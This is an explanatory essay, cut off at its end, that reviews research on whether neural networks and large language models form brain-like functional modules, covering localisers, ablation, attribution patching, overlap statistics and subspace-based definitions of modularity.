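# Modular organisation in neural networks and its resemblance to modular memory in brains

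## What a module is and what it means to memorise

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure starts the strengths at random, feeds the network examples, and adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a very large number of times. The finished network may translate, do arithmetic or label photographs, but training doesn't produce a record of which part does what. A *module* is a part of the network that does one kind of work largely independently of the rest, and modularity is the degree to which a network has such parts.

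Neuroscientists have long asked whether brains have modules. They also ask where a brain stores a memory, and they call the lasting physical change in brain cells that stores a particular memory an *engram*. People who study language models now ask whether different parts of a network do different work, and whether something the network has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, is stored in a particular place inside it. They disagree on both questions, and some of the disagreement is about what words mean. From here on, *neuron* always means one hidden unit of an artificial network, and *brain neuron* means the biological cell.

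### Transformers and two older kinds of network

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes text cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds something to every vector. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position, "is", into a probability for every token it knows. If training went well, "Paris" gets one of the highest probabilities.

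Each layer has two halves. The first consists of *attention heads*, which copy information from one token position to another; a head might carry something about "France" forward to "is". The second half is the *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. In the simplest version, each neuron *i* of the MLP layer computes

*aᵢ = f(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)*

where *x* is the vector at that position, *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* are numbers learned in training, and *f* is a simple non-linear function. The layer then adds *aᵢ* times another learned vector, *vᵢ*, to the position's running total. So a neuron responds to some pattern in *x* and writes a fixed contribution in proportion to its response. That arrangement looks a little like looking something up, which is partly why people hunting for stored facts tend to start with the MLP layers.

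The learned numbers *w*, *b* and *v* are *weights*, which stay the same whatever text comes in. The values *aᵢ* are *activations*, which exist only while the network processes a particular text. Anything a model retains from training must therefore be in its weights, whereas a name a user has just typed is present only in the activations.

Image classifiers and recurrent networks also appear often in this literature. Image classifiers take an image's pixels and return a category. Many are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image. Their early layers detect edges and textures, and their later layers respond to more abstract features. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives this division as an early example of specialised regions. Recurrent networks take their input step by step and feed their activity back in at the next step, so they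 can hold information over time. Researchers often train small ones on tasks used in animal and human experiments.

### Separate wiring and separate work

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes structural from functional modularity. A network has *structural modularity* if its units form groups with dense connections within each group and sparse connections between groups. It has *functional modularity* if different tasks depend on different parts of the network, regardless of how those parts are connected.

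Béna and Goodman's own experiment shows that a network's function cannot be inferred from its wiring alone. They built a recurrent network from two modules of 25 neurons each, densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other. Each module saw an image of a different handwritten digit. The task required recognising a digit and also knowing whether the two digits were both odd, both even or mixed, so the modules needed to exchange roughly one bit of information. To check whether each module specialised in its own digit, Béna and Goodman trained a second network to read the digits' identities from each module's activity, and they also measured the effect of silencing a module. Even at levels that a standard graph score rates as very modular (in this set-up, fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections), the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply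 only when almost no cross-connections remained. Béna and Goodman describe the network as a toy, and it cannot settle whether a large language model would behave the same way.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) argues that two independent computations can be spread over every neuron in a layer and still be separable. For example, one neuron's activation could be *g + m* and another's *g − m*, where *g* represents the grammar of a sentence and *m* its meaning. Silencing either neuron would disrupt both grammar and meaning, but removing the activity that the two neurons share would remove only *g* and leave *m* intact. The shared activity lies along a direction in the layer's activity, and a set of such directions spans a *subspace*.

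The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a demanding standard for how separate a module must be. In Béna and Goodman's summary of his account, a module responds only to its own kind of input, can be damaged without affecting the others, and has restricted access to information outside itself. *Multilevel Interpretability* treats modularity as a matter of degree. It uses "functional specialisation" for any consistent use of one part for one function, and "modular" for the pronounced cases. Most of the research on trained networks uses something closer to this looser sense.

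Modules also differ in whether a designer put them there. In a mixture-of-experts model, the designer gives a layer several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The motive is mostly efficiency, as Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, because only part of the network has to run for each token. The designer builds in the division into experts but usually doesn't specify what each expert will do.

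*Emergent modularity* is modularity that appears through training without anyone designing it. Han and colleagues give two examples. A convolutional network from 2022 learned to recognise both faces and objects and split into two sub-networks, one for each. A set of simple recurrent networks from 2019 learned many tasks and developed groups of neurons that were each active during only one task. Béna and Goodman's network is only partly emergent, because they built in the wiring and then examined whether specialisation would emerge. Emergent cases matter more in the dispute about trained networks, since a built-in division mainly reflects the designer's decision.

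### Four networks in the human brain

Researchers who compare language models with the brain's division of labour usually have four cortical networks in mind. Neuroscientists find such networks with a *functional localiser*. They scan a person's brain activity during two tasks that ideally differ in only one respect, and subtract one scan from the other.

The language network covers frontal, temporal and parietal regions, on the left side of the brain in most people. It responds more to reading sentences than to reading lists of made-up words. The multiple demand network consists mainly of frontal and parietal regions on both sides. Its activity increases as a task gets harder, whether the task is arithmetic, a logic puzzle or remembering locations on a grid.

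The theory of mind network lies around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and along the brain's midline. It becomes active when people think about what someone else believes. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) describes a localiser that contrasts stories about a false belief with stories about a false photograph. The intuitive physics network supports reasoning about the physical world, such as whether a stack will stay up or an object will float.

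### What brain injury can show

The language and multiple demand networks lie side by side in the frontal lobe. Damage there often lowers *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and some theorists inferred from this that complex thought depends on language. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested this idea in 80 patients with long-standing damage to a limited area of the brain. They used maps of the two networks, drawn from healthy volunteers' scans, to measure how much damage each patient had in each network.

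Patients with more multiple demand damage had lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), but language damage did not predict this loss (0.04). The researchers also tested verbal fluency by asking patients for as many words as possible beginning with F, A and S. Language damage predicted poorer scores on this test (−0.28), but multiple demand damage did not (0.17, in the opposite direction).

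This pattern is a *double dissociation*: damage to part A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to part B does the reverse. The fluid intelligence result alone could mean that problem-solving is fragile and suffers first after any injury, or that the affected patients had larger injuries. Neither explanation accounts for the opposite pattern in fluency. Saha and colleagues call double dissociation neuroscience's gold standard for modularity.

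It is a gold standard, but it has weaknesses. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients. Woolgar and colleagues left out people with obvious aphasia (loss of language after brain damage), which may have kept the worst language injuries out of the sample. Béna and Goodman cite work showing that studies of single injuries can mislead about cause even when they find a double dissociation.

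Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on. Researchers can perform an *ablation*, which means removing or replacing the activity of chosen parts to see which abilities suffer, then undo it and try the next part. They can set a neuron's activation to zero, fix it at its average, or replace it with its value from a different input. Han and colleagues tried all three methods on large language models and got similar results, but the methods may not always agree.

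### Why selectivity is not enough

Ablating everything in turn is slow, so researchers often begin with *selectivity*, the degree to which a unit responds to one task or category more than to others. Selectivity can be measured from a recording alone, but a recording shows only correlation. Béna and Goodman borrow a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson: a car's speedometer tracks its speed very well, but studying it would explain little about what moves the car. Similarly, removing a selective neuron may change little, because later layers may not use its output or other neurons may carry the same information. A neuron that responds to everything, meanwhile, may be needed for every task.

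The early evidence came from image classifiers. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit that responds to beds and whose removal barely lowers a classifier's overall accuracy. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports little relationship between a unit's selectivity and its importance to the network. Counting only the category most harmed by each unit's removal gave a weak link (a correlation of about −0.22). Some selective units were critical for one category, but many were unimportant. By contrast, the paper with the bed unit finds selectivity a reasonably good predictor of harm to particular categories. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating single units in a trained network, as both studies did, cannot show whether the network needed to *learn* selective units.

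The problem persists in larger models. Jamaa and colleagues applied the theory of mind localiser and an arithmetic localiser for the multiple demand network to 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. They silenced the 1% of units that each localiser ranked highest. Accuracy on matching tests fell no more than when they silenced random units, and on one set of mathematics problems, silencing the *least* active units did more damage. Silencing the arithmetic units also lowered accuracy on theory of mind tests more than silencing the theory of mind units did. These results could reflect limitations of the localisers, since the theory of mind contrast used only ten stories of each kind and the researchers looked only at the output of each layer, not at the neurons inside it.

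The method used to rank neurons also affects the results. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for language-specific neurons in 17 models and found them, but an asymmetry between the languages reversed when the researchers changed the ranking method.

Selective units sometimes matter. In the image network of *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, stronger responses in face-selective units went with larger losses of recognition when those units were silenced (a correlation of about −0.6). Selectivity is a decent way to choose candidate units, but ablation is still needed to test whether the network relies on them. In people, researchers also dispute whether faces and other objects share one recognition system. *Congenital prosopagnosia without object agnosia?* (Geskin and Behrmann, 2017)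 reviewed four decades of cases of lifelong difficulty with faces to address this dispute.

### Why researchers want to find modules

Interpretability research tries to work out how trained networks produce their answers, and modules would make that much easier. If one identifiable part of a model handled other people's beliefs, for example, researchers could study that part without first understanding the billions of other weights. They could monitor it while the model runs, perhaps with fairly crude tools, or try to remove it by setting its weights to zero and retraining the model to recover any useful ability lost with it. All of this depends on the part being separate enough that the rest of the model works without it, and on its matching a trait that someone wants to monitor or remove. Researchers hope to do the same with stored information that developers want removed, such as private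 details or hazardous material.

### Three things people call memorising

A model has *factual knowledge* when it can state a fact in different wordings without being given it in the prompt. A model that knows the capital of France can complete "The capital of France is", answer a direct question, and correct a user who claims it is Lyon. A single correct completion is poor evidence of factual knowledge, because the model may just have seen that sentence many times.

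*Verbatim memorisation* is a model's word-for-word reproduction of a training text when prompted with its opening. Experimenters test for it by checking whether the model's continuation matches the original. A model could recite a software licence perfectly but fail a simple question about what the licence permits, or know a fact but be unable to reproduce any sentence it learned the fact from.

The idea of *memorised exceptions* comes mostly from work on image classifiers. Suppose someone labels one photograph of a cat "truck" and leaves it in the training set. No general rule about cats or trucks gives that answer, so if the trained network labels this photograph "truck" and other cats "cat", it must have stored something specific to that image. Wrong labels are useful because the experimenter knows which answers cannot have come from a general rule. With facts, it is harder to separate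 memorising from generalising, since a model can often predict from the name that a person called Giuseppe was born in Italy.

A result about one of these need not hold for the others. A fact about Paris may be supported by thousands of documents, while a wrong label is attached to a single image. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* reports that image classifiers that merely memorised their training data lost accuracy under ablation much more readily than classifiers that generalised to new images, which is an early hint that memorising leaves a network more fragile. But those networks had memorised instead of learning the general rule, whereas a language model does both in the same set of weights.

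## The view that language models divide their work as the human cortex does

Han and colleagues argue that large language models come to divide their work much as the human cortex does, with largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people and reasoning about the physical world. They borrow their reasoning from evolutionary biology. Bats and whales are only distantly related, so their shared echolocation suggests that it solves a real problem and isn't an accident of one lineage's history. Comparing human brains can't provide this kind of evidence, because nearly all share the same broad division.

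Brains also have to save energy, and keeping most neurons quiet during any one task helps them do so. The division of work in the brain might therefore reflect this need and have little to do with thinking. A language model has no comparable need to limit how many of its neurons it uses. If it still divides its work in the same way, the division can't depend on a need to save energy. Han and colleagues suspect that the real reason is interference between different computations.

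### Faces, objects and sentences

Researchers first saw brain-like divisions in simpler networks. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network that split into one part for faces and another for objects. They also found separation, to varying degrees, for other visual categories. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the network's early steps used general visual machinery and only the final stages had parts dedicated to faces, as in the brain. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist on the team, concluded that people have a separate system for faces because that is "what an optimized solution looks like". This is a strong conclusion to draw from one kind of visual network, and Dobs and colleagues present the inference from networks to brains as a conjecture.

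AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for a language network in language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, the same kind of material that neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain scan. They treated each number in a layer's output vector as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and vectors 4,096 numbers long has 131,072 units. They then picked out the units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with non-words.

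Ablating the top 1% of these units badly impaired the models' language. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", one model repeated the word "fool". When the researchers instead ablated the same number of random units, the models still produced the usual ending, except for one that wrote "lamb" instead of "dog". Ablating as little as 0.125% lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The chosen units also responded to new material much as the human language network does. They responded most to proper sentences and least to scrambled nonsense, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between. They responded less to equations and computer code than to language.

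The same approach worked much less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for mathematical reasoning in only three of ten models, and for theory of mind in four of ten. They tested no models above 13 billion parameters and thought larger ones might specialise more. But Jamaa and colleagues included models of up to 90 billion parameters, and their localisers did no better than random choice, so size is probably not the explanation.

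People with severe aphasia can often still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model couldn't do any task set in words once it had lost its language units. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle later compared language circuits with the circuits for everything else and found them only partly separate.

### Working back from the answer

A localiser finds units that respond to something, whether or not the model uses them. Han and colleagues used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's answer. They assembled 46 tasks:

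- 8 language tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are" or giving an invented word its plural
- 20 formal reasoning tasks, made up of 9 in arithmetic, 4 in logic and 7 in code and algorithms
- 9 physical reasoning tasks, such as whether an object floats or sinks
- 9 social reasoning tasks, such as what somebody feels, wants or believes

Each task consists of *minimal pairs*, two versions of a problem that differ slightly and have different answers. "86 + 15 =" goes with "86 + 16 =", and "Ali just won the competition" goes with "Ali just lost the competition". The researchers run both versions through the model and record the activation of every neuron in the MLP layers. Each neuron *i* then gets a score:

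*sᵢ = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∂L/∂zᵢ*

*zᵢ* is the neuron's activation on the original version and *z′ᵢ* is its activation on the alternative. *L* measures how strongly the model prefers the original's answer to the alternative's. The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which *L* changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after "The keys on the table" and 0.5 after "The key on the table", and the gradient is 0.1. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15, which is roughly how much the preference for "are" would weaken if the neuron's activation were lowered from 2.0 to 0.5.

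A neuron scores high only if both terms are large. Many neurons react differently to "key" and "keys" but do not affect the verb, so their gradients are close to zero. The score is an estimate because it assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change. But one calculation scores every neuron in the model, whereas testing them one at a time would take more than a million runs.

Han and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, so none is close to the best models of late 2026. For each task, the researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the examples and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which came to 1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. A task counted for a model only if the model got both versions right at least 60% of the time, compared with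 25% by guessing. One model passed all 46 tasks and another passed only 35.

The formula gives a neuron a score of zero if its activation is the same on both versions of a problem, even if the model can't solve the problem without it. The activations a model uses to read English will mostly cancel out in this way. The researchers also computed the scores only at the last token of the prompt, so they don't count work that MLP neurons did on earlier tokens. The 0.1% lists therefore contain the neurons that favour one answer over the other, and leave out many of the others involved in producing the answer.

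### Overlap within and between domains

To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one list. This ratio, the *Jaccard index*, is 0% for lists with nothing in common and 100% for identical lists. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. In each of the six models, same-domain overlap was between 3.5 and 5.9 times cross-domain overlap. The ranking of task pairs by overlap was also similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.70).

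The researchers then ran a clustering program on the overlaps without labelling the tasks by domain. It sorted the tasks into four groups that almost matched the domains, with an *adjusted Rand index* of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is a random grouping. Because the researchers set the number of groups to four, the result supports where they drew the boundaries but not the number of domains.

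Related work supports the idea that units are shared within language. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) located the units in seven models that respond most to 67 points of English grammar, and found that different kinds of grammatical agreement rely on the same units. The two studies have authors in common, so this support is not fully independent.

The four networks occupy different places in the cortex, but in the models the neurons for all four domains are mixed together and concentrated in the same middle and late layers. The domains differ mainly in which individual neurons they use. Only the language neurons also appear in the early layers in any number. Han and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model first processes the meaning of the text and then reasons about it. That's plausible, but their scores come only from the last token, and the model will have done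 much of that initial processing before then.

### How much overlap chance would produce

An overlap of 3.0% sounds like next to nothing. But two random lists would overlap far less. Suppose each list contains a fraction *p* of all the neurons. A neuron on the first list then has a probability *p* of being on the second as well, and the expected overlap is about

*p / (2 − p)*

For *p* = 0.001 this gives 0.05%, so tasks from different domains share about sixty times as many neurons as expected by chance, and tasks from the same domain share about 230 times as many.

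The comparison is valid only if 3.0% is a raw value. Han and colleagues rescaled the overlaps for one of their diagrams so that every task's overlaps add up to the same total, but they state in their supplement that this is for display only and that all the statistics use the raw values.

In the smallest model, each task's list of top neurons has 1,311 entries. Two random lists of that length would have one or two neurons in common, while two tasks from different domains share about 80 and two from the same domain about 260. "Largely distinct" is a fair description of different domains, since about 94% of each list is missing from the other, but the overlap is far above chance, so the domains clearly aren't independent. Even within a domain, two tasks typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons, and there is no fixed block of arithmetic-and-logic neurons that every formal task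 uses.

The figure of sixty times is somewhat too high, because it assumes that any neuron in the model could have been selected. Most of the selected neurons are in the middle and late layers. If all of them came from one third of the network, chance would give 0.15%, and 3.0% would still be twenty times that. Some of the sharing may come from the format of the tasks. Every task ends with a choice of one token over another, so neurons that help turn any decision into a word could appear on many lists.

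The cut-off of 0.1% is also a choice, and Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with three others. The chance column in this table uses the formula above:

| Neurons kept per task | Chance overlap | Different domains | Same domain | Same ÷ different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 1.4 |

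Same-domain tasks overlap more at every cut-off, by a statistically significant margin, but the advantage shrinks from more than fivefold to 1.4-fold as the lists get longer. Han and colleagues suggest this happens because longer lists include weaker, less specialised neurons and because large sets tend to overlap anyway. The second reason can't explain much, since subtracting the chance overlap from both figures in the bottom row raises the ratio only to about 1.5. Specialisation seems to be concentrated in a small group of top-ranked neurons, with much more sharing among those ranked lower.

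### What happens when the neurons change

Attribution scores are estimates, so Han and colleagues tested them by intervening. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, they took the top 0.1% of neurons for the first task, ran the model on the second task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the values they would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

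The domains differ a good deal:

| Domain | Its neurons, its own tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

(Average loss of accuracy in percentage points. In the first column the neurons always come from a different task in the same domain.)

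Language and formal reasoning show a convincing double dissociation, and no study of brain injury could test nearly as many combinations. The evidence is weaker for social reasoning, where disabling the domain's own neurons lowers scores by 7.9 points and disabling other domains' neurons lowers them by 3.7. Neither of the social comparisons is statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The average of 25.9 also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain had equal weight, the average would be about 19.

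The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Han and colleagues prefer replacement because it keeps every activation within its normal range, whereas a neuron's activation may rarely be zero. But replacement also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. They tried the alternatives on one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. Formal reasoning lost 32.9 points under replacement, 8.0 when they held the neurons at their average and 6.2 when they set them to zero. Physical reasoning lost 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points respectively. Same-domain losses were larger than cross-domain losses under every method, so the pattern holds. The smaller figures are probably a better guide to what would happen if the neurons went silent, as brain neurons do after an injury, and by that measure the models kept most of their performance.

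Replacing more of the top-ranked neurons does more damage to both same-domain tasks and other tasks. In the same model, replacing the top 5% of neurons lowered scores by 43.0 points on same-domain tasks and 16.6 points on other tasks. Removing an ability more completely would therefore do more harm to other abilities, because the neurons ranked below the top 0.1% still matter to the task but are much less specific to it.

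The language row seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could not handle language at all without their language units. When Han and colleagues replaced language neurons, performance on reasoning tasks hardly changed. The likeliest explanation is that the two methods pick out different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which finds whatever a model needs to read at all. Han and colleagues compared minimal pairs, such as sentences that differ only in "key" or "keys". The rest of the sentence cancels out, so this finds only what the model needs to get the verb right. A model with damaged grammar can still read a maths problem. Han and colleagues' result shows that grammar and word knowledge can be separated from reasoning, but attribution patching on minimal pairs can't test whether reading in general can be.

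Han and colleagues also give one example of free writing, in which they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model gave correct physics with grammatical errors when its language neurons were set to zero, and wrote grammatical sentences that reached the wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were set to zero. This illustrates the division well, but it is a single example and uses the 5% cut-off, where the domains overlap much more.

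### Could shared wording explain the groups?

Physics problems mention objects and materials, and problems about people mention feelings. A model that responded only to the topic of each problem might use similar neurons for similar topics, and so produce the four groups without any modules for reasoning. Han and colleagues give two replies to this objection.

The first is a comparison with GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that can represent what words mean but fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. It got both versions right on 77% of the language problems, but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social problems. These last three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 tended to give the same answer to both versions. Its same-domain overlap was 2.67 times its cross-domain overlap, mostly because of the language tasks. Without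 them, the ratio fell to 1.57.

This makes it less likely that the method produces four modules from any model at all. It is a weaker test of whether topic alone could produce them, because GPT-2 small is hundreds of times smaller than the other models and presumably represents topics less richly. Also, if a model can't tell the two versions apart, attribution patching has little to trace. The supplement calls GPT-2's effect "an order of magnitude weaker", which overstates the contrast. By the paper's own measure of effect size, GPT-2 scored 0.37 and the large models at least 0.68, about a factor of two. A better comparison would be a large model partway through training that handles topics well but can't yet reason.

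For their second reply, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts directly, in four ways, and ran the same clustering on each. Simple word counts recovered the domains poorly (a Rand index of 0.12), as did the vectors that one of the large models uses to represent its input tokens (0.04). Two measures that capture more of a text's meaning reached 0.36 and 0.39, about half of the 0.78 from the neurons. On all four measures, tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than their similarity predicted, but the extra sharing was much smaller with the best measure of sentence meaning (a coefficient of 0.14, against 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three). Meaning seems to account for a fair part of the pattern, but not all of it.

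Some of the tasks leave room for other explanations. Seven of the nine physical tasks begin with two worked examples in a fixed format, and three of the social tasks use a similar format. In those seven physical tasks, the two versions of a problem also describe quite different scenes. For example, a torch shines on charcoal in one version and on a steel knife in the other, so the versions differ in more than whether light bounces off. In three of the four logic tasks, the only change is from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?". Neurons that score well on those three tasks may be responding to the changed word rather than carrying out the inference.

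Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled the wording more tightly, in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They gave a model the same expression, such as "2 * 1 + 3", and asked it either to calculate the answer or to write the expression out in words. They also gave it sums in both numerals and number words. For each task they traced a *circuit*, the most important 2.5% of the connections between attention heads and MLP layers. The circuits for sums in numerals and in number words were relatively similar, but those for calculating an expression and writing it out were not, even though the expression was the same. This suggests that the circuits depended more on the task than on the input text.

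The researchers then checked whether one task's circuit could do another task's work. They ran the model on task A, kept the normal activity on the connections in task B's circuit, and gave every other connection the activity from a version of the problem with a different answer. The score is

*F = (m_B − m_alt) / (m_orig − m_alt)*

where *m* is the model's preference for the right answer: *m_orig* on the original problem, *m_alt* on the altered one, and *m_B* when only B's circuit has the original activity. A score of 1 means that B's circuit is enough to restore the normal preference, and 0 means that it contributes nothing. Arithmetic circuits did badly on linguistic tasks and linguistic circuits did badly on arithmetic.

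The models showed no clear sign of a shared circuit even for two tasks chosen to be as alike as possible. One task was to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other was to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Linguists have long noted that sums and sentences both nest parts inside parts, and some experiments on people suggest that the two interact. The circuit for parsing sums didn't match the circuits for other arithmetic either, and Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't solve sums step by step as people do. If so, language and arithmetic may be separate in models partly for a reason that doesn't apply to people.

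Kisako and colleagues also warn that a low overlap doesn't prove independence, since a few shared connections could be essential to many tasks. The same could be true of the 80 or so neurons that tasks from different domains share in Han's smallest model. The ablation results are some evidence against this, because the replaced neurons included the shared ones and tasks from other domains still lost only 2.5 points on average. But the ablations didn't test the neurons that score zero because they do the same work on both versions of a problem.

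### How much of this is about brains

Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested many of their 46 tasks against brain activity. They assigned each task to a brain network according to what neuroscientists think the network does, and call these assignments well-motivated hypotheses. For example, they placed judging whether it is appropriate to open a sibling's package with theory of mind because it seemed to belong there. The models' neurons therefore match the way neuroscientists classify the tasks, but for many tasks it is unknown whether they also match what happens in the brain.

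Most people would sort the tasks into roughly the same four groups without having heard of the multiple demand network, so agreement between models and brains is more impressive where common sense could go either way. Computer code is the best example, because it has vocabulary and grammar and might well have belonged with language. Brain scans show that people understand code mainly with the multiple demand network, and in the models the code tasks share many more neurons with arithmetic than tasks from different domains usually do. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a quite different method and found a compatible result, with their language units responding less to code than to ordinary language.

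Han and colleagues propose using models to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then scanning people to test the prediction. A few correct predictions about tasks that common sense can't assign to a network would be stronger evidence of a shared organisation than the match with the existing four categories.

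## The view that modules lie in patterns of activity, not in single neurons

Han and colleagues looked for modules by counting the neurons that tasks share. This method works only if a network keeps different computations in different neurons. Saha and colleagues argue that many networks don't, and that researchers have been too quick to conclude that a network isn't modular because none of its neurons are specialised. In their view, a module can be a subspace of the network's activity instead of a group of neurons.

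### Neurons with more than one job

A neuron has *mixed selectivity* if it responds to a combination of things. Neuroscientists often find this in the prefrontal cortex, where a single neuron may respond to some mixture of the motion of dots, their colour and the rule the animal is following. Some theorists think the mixing is useful because it keeps behaviour flexible.

*Superposition* is a related idea from research on artificial networks. A layer with two neurons can have only two perpendicular directions. If the layer represents three features, their directions can lie 120 degrees apart, but then each feature interferes with reading the other two. The interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

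Both ideas describe how a network represents features. Saha and colleagues point out that this is not enough to tell whether the network is modular, because modularity depends on whether someone can disrupt one computation without disrupting another.

The two neurons from the opening section have activations *a₁ = g + m* and *a₂ = g − m*, where *g* represents grammar and *m* meaning. If *g* is 3 and *m* is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Later layers can recover *g* as half the sum and *m* as half the difference. Silencing either neuron distorts both values.

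We can plot the activity as a point on a graph with one neuron on each axis. Changing *g* moves the point along one diagonal, and changing *m* moves it along the other. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one axis measures only *g* and the other only *m*. If we then set the *g* coordinate to zero and turn the axes back, the activations become 1 and −1, from which later layers recover *g* = 0 and *m* = 1. This removes the information about grammar without changing the information about meaning, even though each neuron carried both.

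### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues generalise this example to layers of any size. They multiply a layer's activity **h** by a matrix *Q* to get new coordinates, *z = Q***h**, and divide these into three blocks: *z_A* for one function, *z_B* for the other and *z_res* for everything else. To ablate a function, they set its block to zero and convert back with the inverse of *Q*. The three levels differ in what *Q* may do:

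- **Unit:** *Q* may only reorder the neurons, so each module has to be a separate group of neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** *Q* may also rotate the axes, which keeps all lengths and angles the same.
- **Linear:** *Q* may be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch the activity too unevenly, so the modules' directions needn't be perpendicular.

Rotation isn't always enough to separate *g* and *m*. Suppose the activations are *a₁ = 2g + m* and *a₂ = g + m*. The directions for *g* and *m* are then only about 18 degrees apart, so no pair of perpendicular axes lines up with both. A linear map can still separate them, because *a₁ − a₂* equals *g* and *2a₂ − a₁* equals *m*. However, this map stretches some directions about seven times as much as others. This ratio is called the map's *condition number*, and it is 1 for a rotation. Saha and colleagues limit the condition number because a map with a very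 high one can magnify tiny differences in activity until they look important.

Each level includes the one before, so a network that is modular at the unit level is modular at all three. If a module has its own neurons, other parts of the network need connections only to those neurons to use it, and an injury to them can leave everything else intact. A module that exists only as a subspace has neither advantage, but someone who knows the right map can still switch it off.

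### How the dispute began

In 2019 a team at New York University trained recurrent networks to do 20 tasks each, of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The team mostly analysed networks with the *softplus* activation function, ln(1 + eˣ), whose output is always positive. The neurons in these networks formed clusters that each served a subset of the tasks. Silencing one cluster, for example, mainly harmed the tasks that required responding in the opposite direction.

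The team then trained 256 networks with different settings, and the activation function mattered most. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or the similar ReLU function had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with *tanh* (whose output runs from −1 to 1) or a version of tanh without negative outputs had only two clusters, the minimum the clustering program allowed.

Saha and colleagues took this result to mean that tanh networks lack modules, but the original team was a little more cautious. It noted that mixing the activity of a clustered network would hide the clusters from any neuron-by-neuron measure, and it suggested studying the unclustered networks through their overall activity. It also found that neurons in a monkey's frontal cortex were mostly mixed, like those in networks that had learned the tasks one after another with a method that protects earlier learning.

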